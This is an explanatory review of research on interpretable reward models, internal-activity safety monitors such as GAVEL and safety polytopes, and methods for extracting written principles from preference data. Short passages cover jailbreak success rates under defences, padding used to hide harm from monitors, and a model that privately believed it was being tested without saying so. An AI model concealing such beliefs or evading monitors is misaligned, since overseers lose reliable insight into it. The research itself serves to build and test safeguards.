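Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a model called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on 50 million sequences of web text, using hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. In the smaller of their two models, this turned 3,072 numbers into 49,152 features, of which at most 144 could be active at once. They then discarded the later layers and trained the rest on a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is a weighted sum:

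score = Σ_*i* *w*_*i* *z*_*i*

Each feature has one weight, which raises or lowers the score of every reply in which the feature is active. Feature 17289, which the study describes as harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877. Feature 60427, ethical considerations, has a weight of +0.000706. If both were active at a strength of 100, the first would subtract 0.088 from the score and the second would add 0.071, so an ethical tone could cancel most of the penalty for harmful advice. Few policy teams would write such a rule on purpose, and they would have no way to notice it in an ordinary reward model.

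On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6 overall, against 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for Skywork, a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model. On the safety questions, SARM scored 91.3, below Skywork's 94.2. Replacing SARM's trained encoder with a random one of equal size cut its overall score to 68.4, so the learned features contribute to its performance. The benchmark measures whether a model prefers the right reply, and the model never has to decide whether a reply is unsafe in itself, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

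Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, left the language model unchanged and used ready-made autoencoders to find features that were active more often in preferred replies than in rejected ones, or the reverse. They kept the top 128 of each kind, measured how far each hidden state pointed in the directions of these 256 features, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score. They used 1,000 training pairs for each of the two safety datasets.

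The table compares this model's accuracy (the share of pairs it ranked correctly) with that of two versions that used other inputs.

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (attacks) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

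Random directions did only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse than the selected ones. Information about which reply people prefer is evidently spread widely through the hidden state, and a small network can recover it from almost any large set of measurements. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the selected features explain the verdict. Liu and colleagues do report one advantage for the selected directions. When they used each reward model to filter a chatbot's training data, SparseRM produced a slightly better chatbot than the whole-hidden-state version did, by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF.

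SparseRM is also harder to turn into a written rule than SARM. Its scoring network has a hidden layer of 512 units that can combine the 256 measurements in any way, so no feature has a fixed weight to look up.

### Boundaries that specialise in kinds of harm

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, took a geometric approach. They enclosed the safe hidden states in a polytope, a region with flat sides called facets. If *f* is a processed version of the hidden state, each facet *k* is one inequality:

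*φ*_*k* · *f* ≤ *ξ*_*k*

A case is safe if it satisfies every inequality and unsafe if it breaks at least one. This has the same form as a policy that lists violations joined by "or", although each violation here is a weighted sum. The training cases were labelled only as safe or unsafe. Training pushed safe cases inside all the facets and each unsafe case outside at least one, so different facets could specialise in different harms. Before the inequalities are applied, a layer that Chen and colleagues call a concept encoder converts the hidden state into a sparse list, much as an autoencoder does.

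The polytope was trained to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. It classified 91.2% of test cases correctly on Llama2-7B, 90.8% on Ministral-8B and 84.0% on Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary network of the same size scored 97.3%, 92.9% and 87.6%, so the readable form was about two to six percentage points less accurate. These accuracy figures combine false alarms with misses, so they do not show how many innocent requests the polytope would block.

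The polytope did better as a defence. When a hidden state left the safe region, the program moved it back before the model produced its next word. Across nine kinds of attack, this cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B and from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B. Scores on a general knowledge test almost didn't change, but Ministral-8B's replies could become incoherent under many of the attacks.

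Chen and colleagues tested whether the facets specialised by running the polytope on BeaverTails, which sorts its examples into 14 categories of harm, and measuring how much each facet revealed about each category. Without the concept encoder, one facet was closely associated with eight neighbouring categories. With it, the strong associations were more scattered, although one facet still scored above 0.9 out of 1 on four categories. The scores may make the facets look more specialised than they are, because the researchers divided each category's scores by the highest one. The best facet for a category therefore always gets a 1, even if it reveals very little.

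Many facets rarely responded to anything in the training data. A rule writer can ignore them, but because of them the total number of facets is a poor guide to the number of harms the classifier distinguishes.

### Writing the rule over detected states

An autoencoder learns its concepts during training, so they may not include the one a policy team needs. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) chose the concepts first. They defined 23 "cognitive elements", such as threatening someone, telling someone to click a link, or discussing taxation, and then trained a detector to recognise each one in a model's internal activity.

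For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 example sentences. The researchers had the monitored model revise each sentence while thinking about the element, and recorded its activity as it did so. The detector then learned to recognise the elements from these recordings. In use, it reads the model's activity a few tokens at a time, and an element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation. The rules are logical formulas over the elements. The one for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information) reads:

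create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

A reader can check this rule without knowing anything about neural networks. It would also flag a request for help with a CV, because a CV is content that includes personal information. The rule for election propaganda is even broader, since it covers any content about electoral politics. A policy team could spot either problem and rewrite the rule without retraining the detector.

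Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. On the model Mistral-7B, GAVEL's balanced accuracy averaged 96%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones passed. GAVEL's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 2%. A classifier trained on the same kind of internal activity, but with one label for each type of misuse, had a balanced accuracy of 92%. Its false-alarm rate averaged 7% and reached 35% for phishing.

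GAVEL's false-alarm rate is less certain than these results suggest. The main results give a rate of 0% for both online shopping scams and racism, but in a separate comparison of two ways to record the model's activity, GAVEL's usual method had rates of 14% and 9%. On general conversations, the rate was 8.8% in one collection and 0.8% in another. These differences matter a lot when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful and GAVEL catches 95 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, it would also flag about 8,800 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 90 would be correct. At 0.8%, about one flag in nine would be correct.

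Reading the model's internal activity also adds complexity, which is worthwhile only if it detects harm better than simpler methods. On plain harmful conversations, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL when the researchers told GPT-4 what to look for. GAVEL did better when someone tried to hide the harm. After the researchers padded the conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of those that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category.

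A team could use GAVEL to investigate an existing safety classifier, although GAVEL doesn't extract rules from one. If the classifier flags a group of conversations that the written rules allow, the team could check which elements those conversations share and draft a rule from those elements. As with any list of predicates, this works only if someone has already defined the right element.

### Checking the names

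A rule over internal features can be no more accurate than the names given to those features. If feature 17289 in SARM actually responds to numbered instructions of any kind, then "harmful advice lowers the score" is the wrong reading, even though the weight is exact.

SARM's feature names have the weakest support. GPT-4o described what the passages that activated each feature had in common and rated their consistency from 1 to 5 in the same answer. Zhang and colleagues report no human check and acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings. Their examples show why a check would help. GPT-4o described the passages for "ethical considerations" as fitting the theme with no clear deviations, but one of them is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A sentence about reusable computer code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

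The SARM researchers also increased the weight of the feature most associated with safe replies. Scores rose for the preferred replies to safety questions and barely changed elsewhere. This confirms that the feature is active on those replies, but a feature that only recognised polite refusals could have produced the same result. A stricter test would show people only the feature's description and ask them to predict which new passages activate it.

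Liu and colleagues took the names of SparseRM's features from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models write most of the descriptions. Of the ten leading features for TruthfulQA, they list four as related to judging whether a statement is correct. These include "negation or disagreement", "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", and "concluding or summarizing statements", though the last has a less obvious connection to truth. The list doesn't help a safety team much, because it covers only the truthfulness task.

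The polytope study compared its facets with BeaverTails' existing categories, so it did not need a language model to name them. It also masked the text around six words and measured how much each facet's response changed. One facet reacted when "kidnap" was masked but hardly at all for the other five words, while another reacted mainly to "bully". This is better evidence than a description because it tests what happens when the supposed cause is missing. However, the test covers only three facets and six words, and a facet that depends on the word "kidnap" might miss a kidnapping described in other terms.

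In GAVEL, people choose the names first, but each detector must still be tested to see whether it responds to what its name describes. Here, too, the evidence comes largely from language models. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, and GPT-5 validated the conversations, so a detector could have learned something about how GPT-4.1 writes threats. The detectors probably do not rely on particular English words. All the training sentences were in English, yet in four categories of misuse GAVEL caught 86% to 98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%.

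Even when people choose the names of a rule's elements, the readable version can differ from the code. Rozenfeld and colleagues print the phishing rule both in plain words and as a logical formula. The plain version refers to telling someone to *grant* something, but the formula uses the element for telling someone to *provide* something, which GAVEL treats as a separate element. This is probably a slip and is easy to fix, but a person who approved the plain version would not have approved the rule that runs.

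One test of automatic neuron descriptions is whether they help find harmful text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons in language models based on automated descriptions, the passages that activated each neuron most, and its effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The descriptions and passages together are therefore informative, but a rule built from such neurons would probably miss some of what a trained classifier catches.

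### Translating activity into text

A list of named features can express only what it contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but with ordinary prose in place of the list of features. One copy of a language model turns a hidden state into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from that explanation alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original.

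This training does not directly reward explanations for being true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code. For example, the first could write about the weather whenever the hidden state represents a threat, and the second could learn to decode it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

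A related tool, the Jacobian lens, gives single words for the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made it more reliable partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and then filtering out spurious words. Anyone who drafts a rule from the remaining words still has to allow for some being spurious.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's output may miss more. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic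 Vision for Interpretability*, that it had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A policy team that reads translated activity can tolerate more errors than such a monitor, because it has time to check. If a stranger asking for money keeps appearing in the translations for a group of flagged conversations, the team can draft a rule about that and have people test it on new conversations, including some in which a charity is asking.

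## Experiments that turn preference data into written principles

Researchers can also derive written rules from a model's training data without looking inside the model. The reward models described above learned from pairwise preference data. Each item contains a prompt, two replies and a record of which reply a person or another model preferred, but rarely the reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted smaller classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice just as well.

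In Constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to choose between replies, and its choices become training data for another model. Several research groups have tried the reverse, starting with the choices and looking for principles that would explain them.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, state the task as a search for a constitution *c* of at most *n* principles that maximises

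agreement( recorded choices, choices a language model makes when given *c* )

In these experiments, fidelity measures agreement with recorded choices instead of a classifier's verdicts. Findeis and colleagues call this reconstruction accuracy, and random guessing scores 50%. Their program has five steps.

1. **Propose principles.** A language model sees one pair, learns which reply won and suggests reasons, such as "select the more polite output". One of its two prompts asks for bad traits, because annotators sometimes prefer a worse reply.
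2. **Cluster them.** The program turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles with similar embeddings.
3. **Remove duplicates.** It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test each one.** A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for one of the replies or marks the principle as not relevant.
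5. **Keep the best.** The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*, which was five in most of the experiments.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on synthetic data with known principles. One set of 30 pairs followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In another, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, and a third reversed those choices. They then used 65 pairs from AlpacaEval, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, to find principles and another 65 to test them. The table shows how often a language-model judge matched the recorded choices with and without a constitution.

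| Data | Judge | No constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

The reversed data test the principles better than the ordinary AlpacaEval data do. On the ordinary data, GPT-4o already shares most of the annotators' preferences and does slightly better without a constitution, so we learn little about the principles from a score of 68.5%. On the reversed data, the judge has to follow principles it would normally reject. GPT-4o managed this, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same constitutions, mostly did not. The synthetic scores are less informative than they look because the program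 found its principles in the same 30 pairs it was tested on.

The best constitution for the arbitrary tastes reproduced 29 of the 30 choices, and two of its five principles favour blue. But Findeis and colleagues say the data were built to favour green over blue. Ten of the 30 pairs were about colour, so a judge that followed those principles could hardly have scored so well unless the data favoured blue. The description of the data is probably wrong, and a reader can notice this only because the extracted principles are in plain words.

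Testing the principles mattered most. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the last two steps and picked principles at random, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on the arbitrary tastes and from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed AlpacaEval data. A language model can suggest a plausible reason for any choice, but many of its suggestions are wrong.

Even a principle that passes the test may not be the reason for the annotators' choices. The best constitution for ordinary AlpacaEval data begins "Select the response that includes redundant information." Few annotators would have deliberately rewarded redundancy, but they may have liked long answers for other reasons. Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and that a constitution without harmful principles does not prove that the data contain no harmful preferences.

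### Changes to the method

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, noticed that many proposed principles were too specific. One favoured replies that engaged with a user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Choosing a principle at random from each cluster could let one this narrow represent the whole cluster. They therefore asked the language model for more general principles and kept the one closest to the centre of each cluster.

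Their other version also changes what the program clusters. It groups the preference pairs before the language model proposes any principles, using the differences between the two replies' embeddings in content, style and sentiment. The model is then given three similar pairs at once and prompted for a reason they share.

Henneking and Beger tested both versions on three kinds of data. The first was a synthetic set in which GPT-4o rewrote replies to follow one of five principles from *Constitutional AI*. The second came from UltraFeedback and included only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The third was an unaltered sample of human choices about which reply was less harmful. As a control, they gave the judge unrelated principles, such as a preference for cats over dogs.

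| Data | Unrelated principles | Original method | Central principle | Clustered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| UltraFeedback, clear cases | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Human harmlessness choices | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The gains are real only for UltraFeedback. On the harmlessness data, which are closest to a safety team's work, all three methods beat the unrelated principles by only about four points, or 20 of the 500 test pairs. The replies in that dataset often differ very little, and Henneking and Beger say that even people struggle to guess which one was preferred.

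Some researchers have looked for better explanations before clustering. Kingslin and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, had a language model debate each choice in several personas, which improved its predictions on two benchmarks of creative preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws its principles from reasons that people stated. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, but models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks. The model trained on the constitution from stated reasons put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

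People can also correct a system's inferences about their preferences one by one. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, participants could read and edit short phrases describing what the system had inferred about them. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449), restricting the preference model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and the participants' edits improved them further. The named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between chatbot replies, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines, so a rule limited to those dimensions would miss most of the differences between replies.

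### A preference against refusals

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model's proposals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a list of numbers into a few active features. Its input was the difference between the embeddings of the two replies in each pair. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in any one pair, and GPT-5 described each feature from five examples.

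To check each description, they then showed it to another model, which had to decide from the description alone which reply in each of 300 pairs showed the feature more. The studies of reward models above did not include this check. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed. A regression estimated how much each remaining feature changed a reply's chance of winning, with length held constant.

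Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. In the Community Alignment dataset, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The strongest unsafe preference appeared in LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public website where users compare chatbots. A refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found that the losing reply had correctly refused a toxic request and the winner had often produced unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators preferred safer replies, and those that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains a model on contradictory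 preferences about safety.

Movva and colleagues tested whether they could use the finding to repair the data. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and kept them in the training set, but reversed their labels so that the refusal counted as the winner. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. One trained with 1,000 labels reversed scored 46.2%, with no significant change on the other questions. This confirms that the feature identified data that made the model less safe.

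The same relabelling also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A team still couldn't copy the feature's name, "refuses user's request", into a policy, because a rule that rewards all refusals would reward refusing to give a recipe. The missing condition, that the request is toxic, came from reading the pairs. A feature's name can also mislead about why annotators disliked a reply. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators described their politics as centre or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the user's request.

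The method also cannot find a preference unless the replies differ in the relevant way. If both replies in every pair refuse, the choices cannot reveal a preference for or against refusing. The way the replies are generated therefore limits which rules anyone can recover from the data.

On each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues compared their top ten features with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted which reply was preferred, compared with 28 of the 50 principles, and none of the principles captured the preference for unsafe replies in LMArena. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where eight of the ten remained significant in a regression that included both lists, compared with four of the ten features. A safety team could therefore benefit from trying both methods.

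### Who applies the principles

A list of principles also has to produce verdicts, and the principles will often conflict. For example, one may favour the more helpful reply and another the less harmful one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) therefore treats principles as voters, but a constitution seldom explains how to combine their votes.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this omission matters. They divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles from the data. An annotator applies each principle to each pair of replies and votes for A, B or "not applicable". An executor uses the principles or the annotator's votes to make the final choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model usually fills all three roles, which makes it hard to tell what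 the written principles contribute.

Clifford and colleagues used six language models and three datasets: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which covers conversations about values and controversial topics. For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, they selected up to 30 principles and gave the same list to several executors. The language-model judge read the principles and picked the better reply overall. Majority vote counted the annotator's votes. Priority vote followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate in training. Two other executors, a single decision tree and a large collection of trees, learned from the votes.

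The table gives averages on new pairs, for the original principles and for a repaired set called ICAI+.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Collection of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
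| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

When given the same original principles, the judge and majority vote chose different replies in more than a quarter of the pairs. The judge was also more accurate, probably in part because of its own preferences. It could ignore a useless principle or supply a missing one, while majority vote could only count how many principles favored each reply. Findeis and colleagues' results support this explanation, since GPT-4o matched AlpacaEval's annotators better without a constitution.

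The single decision tree did worst, partly because a tree needs many branches to count votes. If 29 principles each vote for A or B and the majority wins, a branch can end in "A" only once it includes 15 votes for A. That leaves at most 14 votes open, so the branch covers at most 2¹⁴ voting patterns. A wins in 2²⁸ patterns, so the tree needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, branches ending in A. Priority vote needs only 59 branches in all, even when principles can abstain. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to follow only a few leading principles.

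The annotator's votes also depend on which model is used. When two different models both marked an original principle as applicable, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its tables give that figure for the ICAI+ principles.) A single model repeated its own earlier vote 80.5% of the time. Changing the model therefore added about eight percentage points of disagreement to the roughly 20 already present with a single model.

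The principles also varied with the model that discovered them. On PRISM, a judge using constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the annotators' choices, respectively. DeepSeek's principles favoured replies that showed understanding of the user's concern or considered relationships. GPT-4o mini's included one about practical advice on cash flow and one against mentioning earlier recipe failures. Accuracy alone is not enough to determine which list better explained the annotators' choices.

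### The ICAI+ repair

Many of the original principles were too narrow to be useful, such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags." When DeepSeek proposed principles for AlpacaEval, the median principle in the final list applied to about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). The principles' median accuracy was 100%, which is easy to reach on two pairs. Findeis and colleagues' default filter would have removed such principles, but Clifford and colleagues instead added whichever principle most improved majority vote on the training data. The original method therefore looks somewhat worse than it might have with its own filter.

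ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or is barely better than chance. If a principle does only slightly better than that, a language model rewrites it using pairs on which it succeeded and counterexamples on which it failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, similar to those AutoSpec adds to formal monitors. For example, one calls for concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

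The judge's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.5%, well within the margin of error. Majority vote gained almost four points and became nearly as accurate as the judge. This is the more useful result, because anyone can check a count of votes. But the judge and majority vote still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs, and agreement between annotator models hardly changed. The models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied (80.9%, down from 82.8%), perhaps because the exceptions made the principles more complicated.

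### Two principles and two verdicts

A small example shows how the same text can produce opposite results. Suppose a constitution contains these principles:

- Select the response that gives concrete steps. (58% accurate in training)
- Select the response that protects people from danger. (62% accurate in training)

A user asks how to burn a wasps' nest out of a loft. Reply A explains how to do it with petrol. Reply B warns that the house could catch fire and recommends a pest controller. The annotator votes for A on the criterion of concrete steps and for B on the criterion of danger.

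Priority vote follows the more accurate principle and chooses reply B, the warning. Majority vote produces a tie, which Clifford and colleagues' rule settles in favour of reply A, the petrol. If the two replies had appeared in the opposite order, majority vote would have chosen the warning. A language-model judge could choose either one, because it is asked only which reply is better overall.

Adding a third principle that favours detailed instructions makes majority vote choose the petrol by two votes to one, whatever the order, even though the new principle nearly repeats the one about concrete steps. Removing duplicates therefore affects the result, because each copy gives the same consideration another vote. Priority vote still chooses the warning, but only because the danger principle scored higher in training. On data from users who vote against refusals, that principle might have scored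 lower, and priority vote would then choose the petrol too.

A constitution's verdicts therefore depend on its executor as well as its text. A team that approves a constitution also needs to approve the executor, and should retest the constitution whenever the executor changes. Clifford and colleagues suggest finding cases whose verdict changes with the executor or annotator and having people review them.

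The team can also write down how the principles combine, either by stating, for example, that danger outweighs helpfulness or by giving each principle a numerical weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) grades replies on rubric items drawn partly from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, and gives the items explicit weights that developers can adjust. Weights set how much danger counts, but it can still be unclear whether a particular reply is dangerous.

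### From preferences to safety verdicts

Clifford and colleagues studied general preferences, so applying their results to safety verdicts is an inference. A preference judge, like the reward models above, only has to pick the better of two replies, whereas a safety classifier can flag both or neither. Safety rules are also usually simple to combine, because one violation is enough to make a case unsafe. The choice of executor may therefore matter less, at least when no exception conflicts with a violation.

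Findeis and colleagues provide a little direct evidence from safety data. They drew constitutions from 100 pairs in which annotators chose the less harmful reply and tested them on 1,000 other pairs. The judge did better with these constitutions than without one, and every constitution included a principle against promoting illegal acts. The constitutions worked poorly on pairs that annotators judged for helpfulness, which suggests that they captured something specific to harm.

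Annotator models do disagree in safety work. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to label requests as safe, unsafe or "dual-use", meaning open to both good and bad uses. For violence, crime and similar subjects, no model labelled more than about 7% of the requests safe. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Llama 3.3 labelled 81% safe, while Gemma 3 labelled only 13% safe and most of the rest dual-use.

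The models' judgments of the replies also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies in the regulated fields as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges were far more lenient. Principles about overt violence will probably transfer between models better than principles about risky advice.

A team could adapt these methods to a safety classifier by pairing each flagged conversation with a similar one that passed, then looking for principles that pick out the flagged one. The team would have to test those principles on single conversations before using them, because a principle such as "flag the more threatening conversation" can't be applied to just one.

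## Experiments that infer an annotator's safety rules from labels

The principles in the previous section had to account for many people's preferences at once, but explaining why two annotators disagree requires a separate set of rules for each. Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from their "safe" or "unsafe" labels on single texts and call these sets of rules Annotator Policy Models. They chose not to ask annotators for their reasons, because that takes extra time and people often explain their decisions inaccurately.

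Inverse Constitutional AI lets a language model phrase each principle freely, but Annotator Policy Models draw every rule from one fixed list of concepts. This makes it easy to compare annotators. When five language models acted as annotators and labelled replies from BeaverTails, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

### From concepts to rules

The method has four steps.

1. **List concepts.** GPT-4o reads the texts in BeaverTails and lists every word or phrase that bears on safety.
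2. **Merge them.** A program removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, and GPT-4o names each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
3. **Mark the texts.** The program compares the embedding of each text with that of each concept and marks the closest concepts as present, about ten per text.
4. **Fit the rules.** It looks for the combination of concepts that best predicts one annotator's labels.

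The concepts are meant to be factual, so that any judgment about harm appears in the annotator's rules. For example, a text can be marked "weaponry" whether or not it is harmful.

Oesterling and colleagues fit two kinds of rule. One is a logistic regression, which gives each concept a weight:

Pr[unsafe] = *σ*( *b* + Σ_*i* *w*_*i* *c*_*i* ), with every *w*_*i* ≥ 0

Here *c*_*i* is 1 if concept *i* is present and 0 otherwise, *b* is a fixed offset, and *σ* converts the total to a probability. For GPT-4o's labels on drugs and weapons, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.328 and "instruction" has a weight of 0.274.

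The other kind is an "OR of ANDs", the disjunctive normal form described earlier. GPT-4o's has twelve clauses, including these four:

weaponry OR explosives and explosive devices OR evasion techniques OR (substances AND drug consumption methods)

Some clauses would make poor policy. On WildGuardMix, the rules for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B include the single word "vaccination", so they flag every text marked with that concept. This is probably because most texts about vaccination in that dataset contain misinformation, but the rules leave that condition out.

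### Why concepts count only towards "unsafe"

No weight can be negative, and no clause can contain "not". Oesterling and colleagues argue that people call a text unsafe because it contains something harmful, such as offensive language, and never because it lacks something harmless, such as restaurant recommendations. Without these restrictions, a program might learn that mentioning food makes a text safer, because few harmful texts in the data mention food. Someone could then get bomb instructions past the rule by adding a sentence about food.

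The restriction also means that adding a concept to a text can never change it from unsafe to safe. Suppose an annotator flags descriptions of weapons but passes news reports about them. The fitted rules can narrow the clause to "weaponry AND instruction", if that separates the cases, but they cannot include an exception for news reports.

Real policies contain many such exceptions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke policies from platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 elementary rules and 92 relations between them. Some relations fit the one-sided form. For example, a ban on depicting violence to celebrate it becomes "violence AND celebration". Others do not, such as when a ban on content about sexual violence exempts posts that condemn it or raise awareness.

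Oesterling and colleagues suggest writing both sides of a distinction as separate concepts, such as "model complies" and "model refuses". For the sexual violence policy, someone would have to add a concept such as "does not condemn the violence" and find a reliable way to detect it.

The restriction may matter little on some data. In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) had language models list the possible harms and benefits of answering a prompt, then combined them using 28 readable weights. When they fitted the weights to 500 labelled prompts, a benefit counted only 7.59% as much as a harm. The system still had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with less than 0.72 for existing moderation systems. But all 500 prompts came from one synthetic dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how often exceptions matter on a news site or a medical forum.

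### What the rules miss

The table gives results for the OR-of-ANDs rules on texts that were not used to fit them. Recall is measured against the annotator's own labels. The BeaverTails figures cover only drugs and weapons.

| Annotator | Accuracy, BeaverTails | Recall, BeaverTails | Accuracy, WildGuardMix | Recall, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
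| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Dataset's own labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

Accuracy ranges from 71% to 91%, but the highest figure is for BeaverTails' own human labels, and accuracy for the language models never exceeds 83%. Recall is sometimes much lower. The rules for Qwen3-4B miss more than half of what the model labels unsafe in BeaverTails. On WildGuardMix they miss 46%, despite having the best accuracy in the column.

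Recall is low partly because of settings a team can change. The fitting program penalises each extra clause, so accepting longer rules could probably raise recall. With the regression, the team can lower the threshold for flagging and accept more false alarms.

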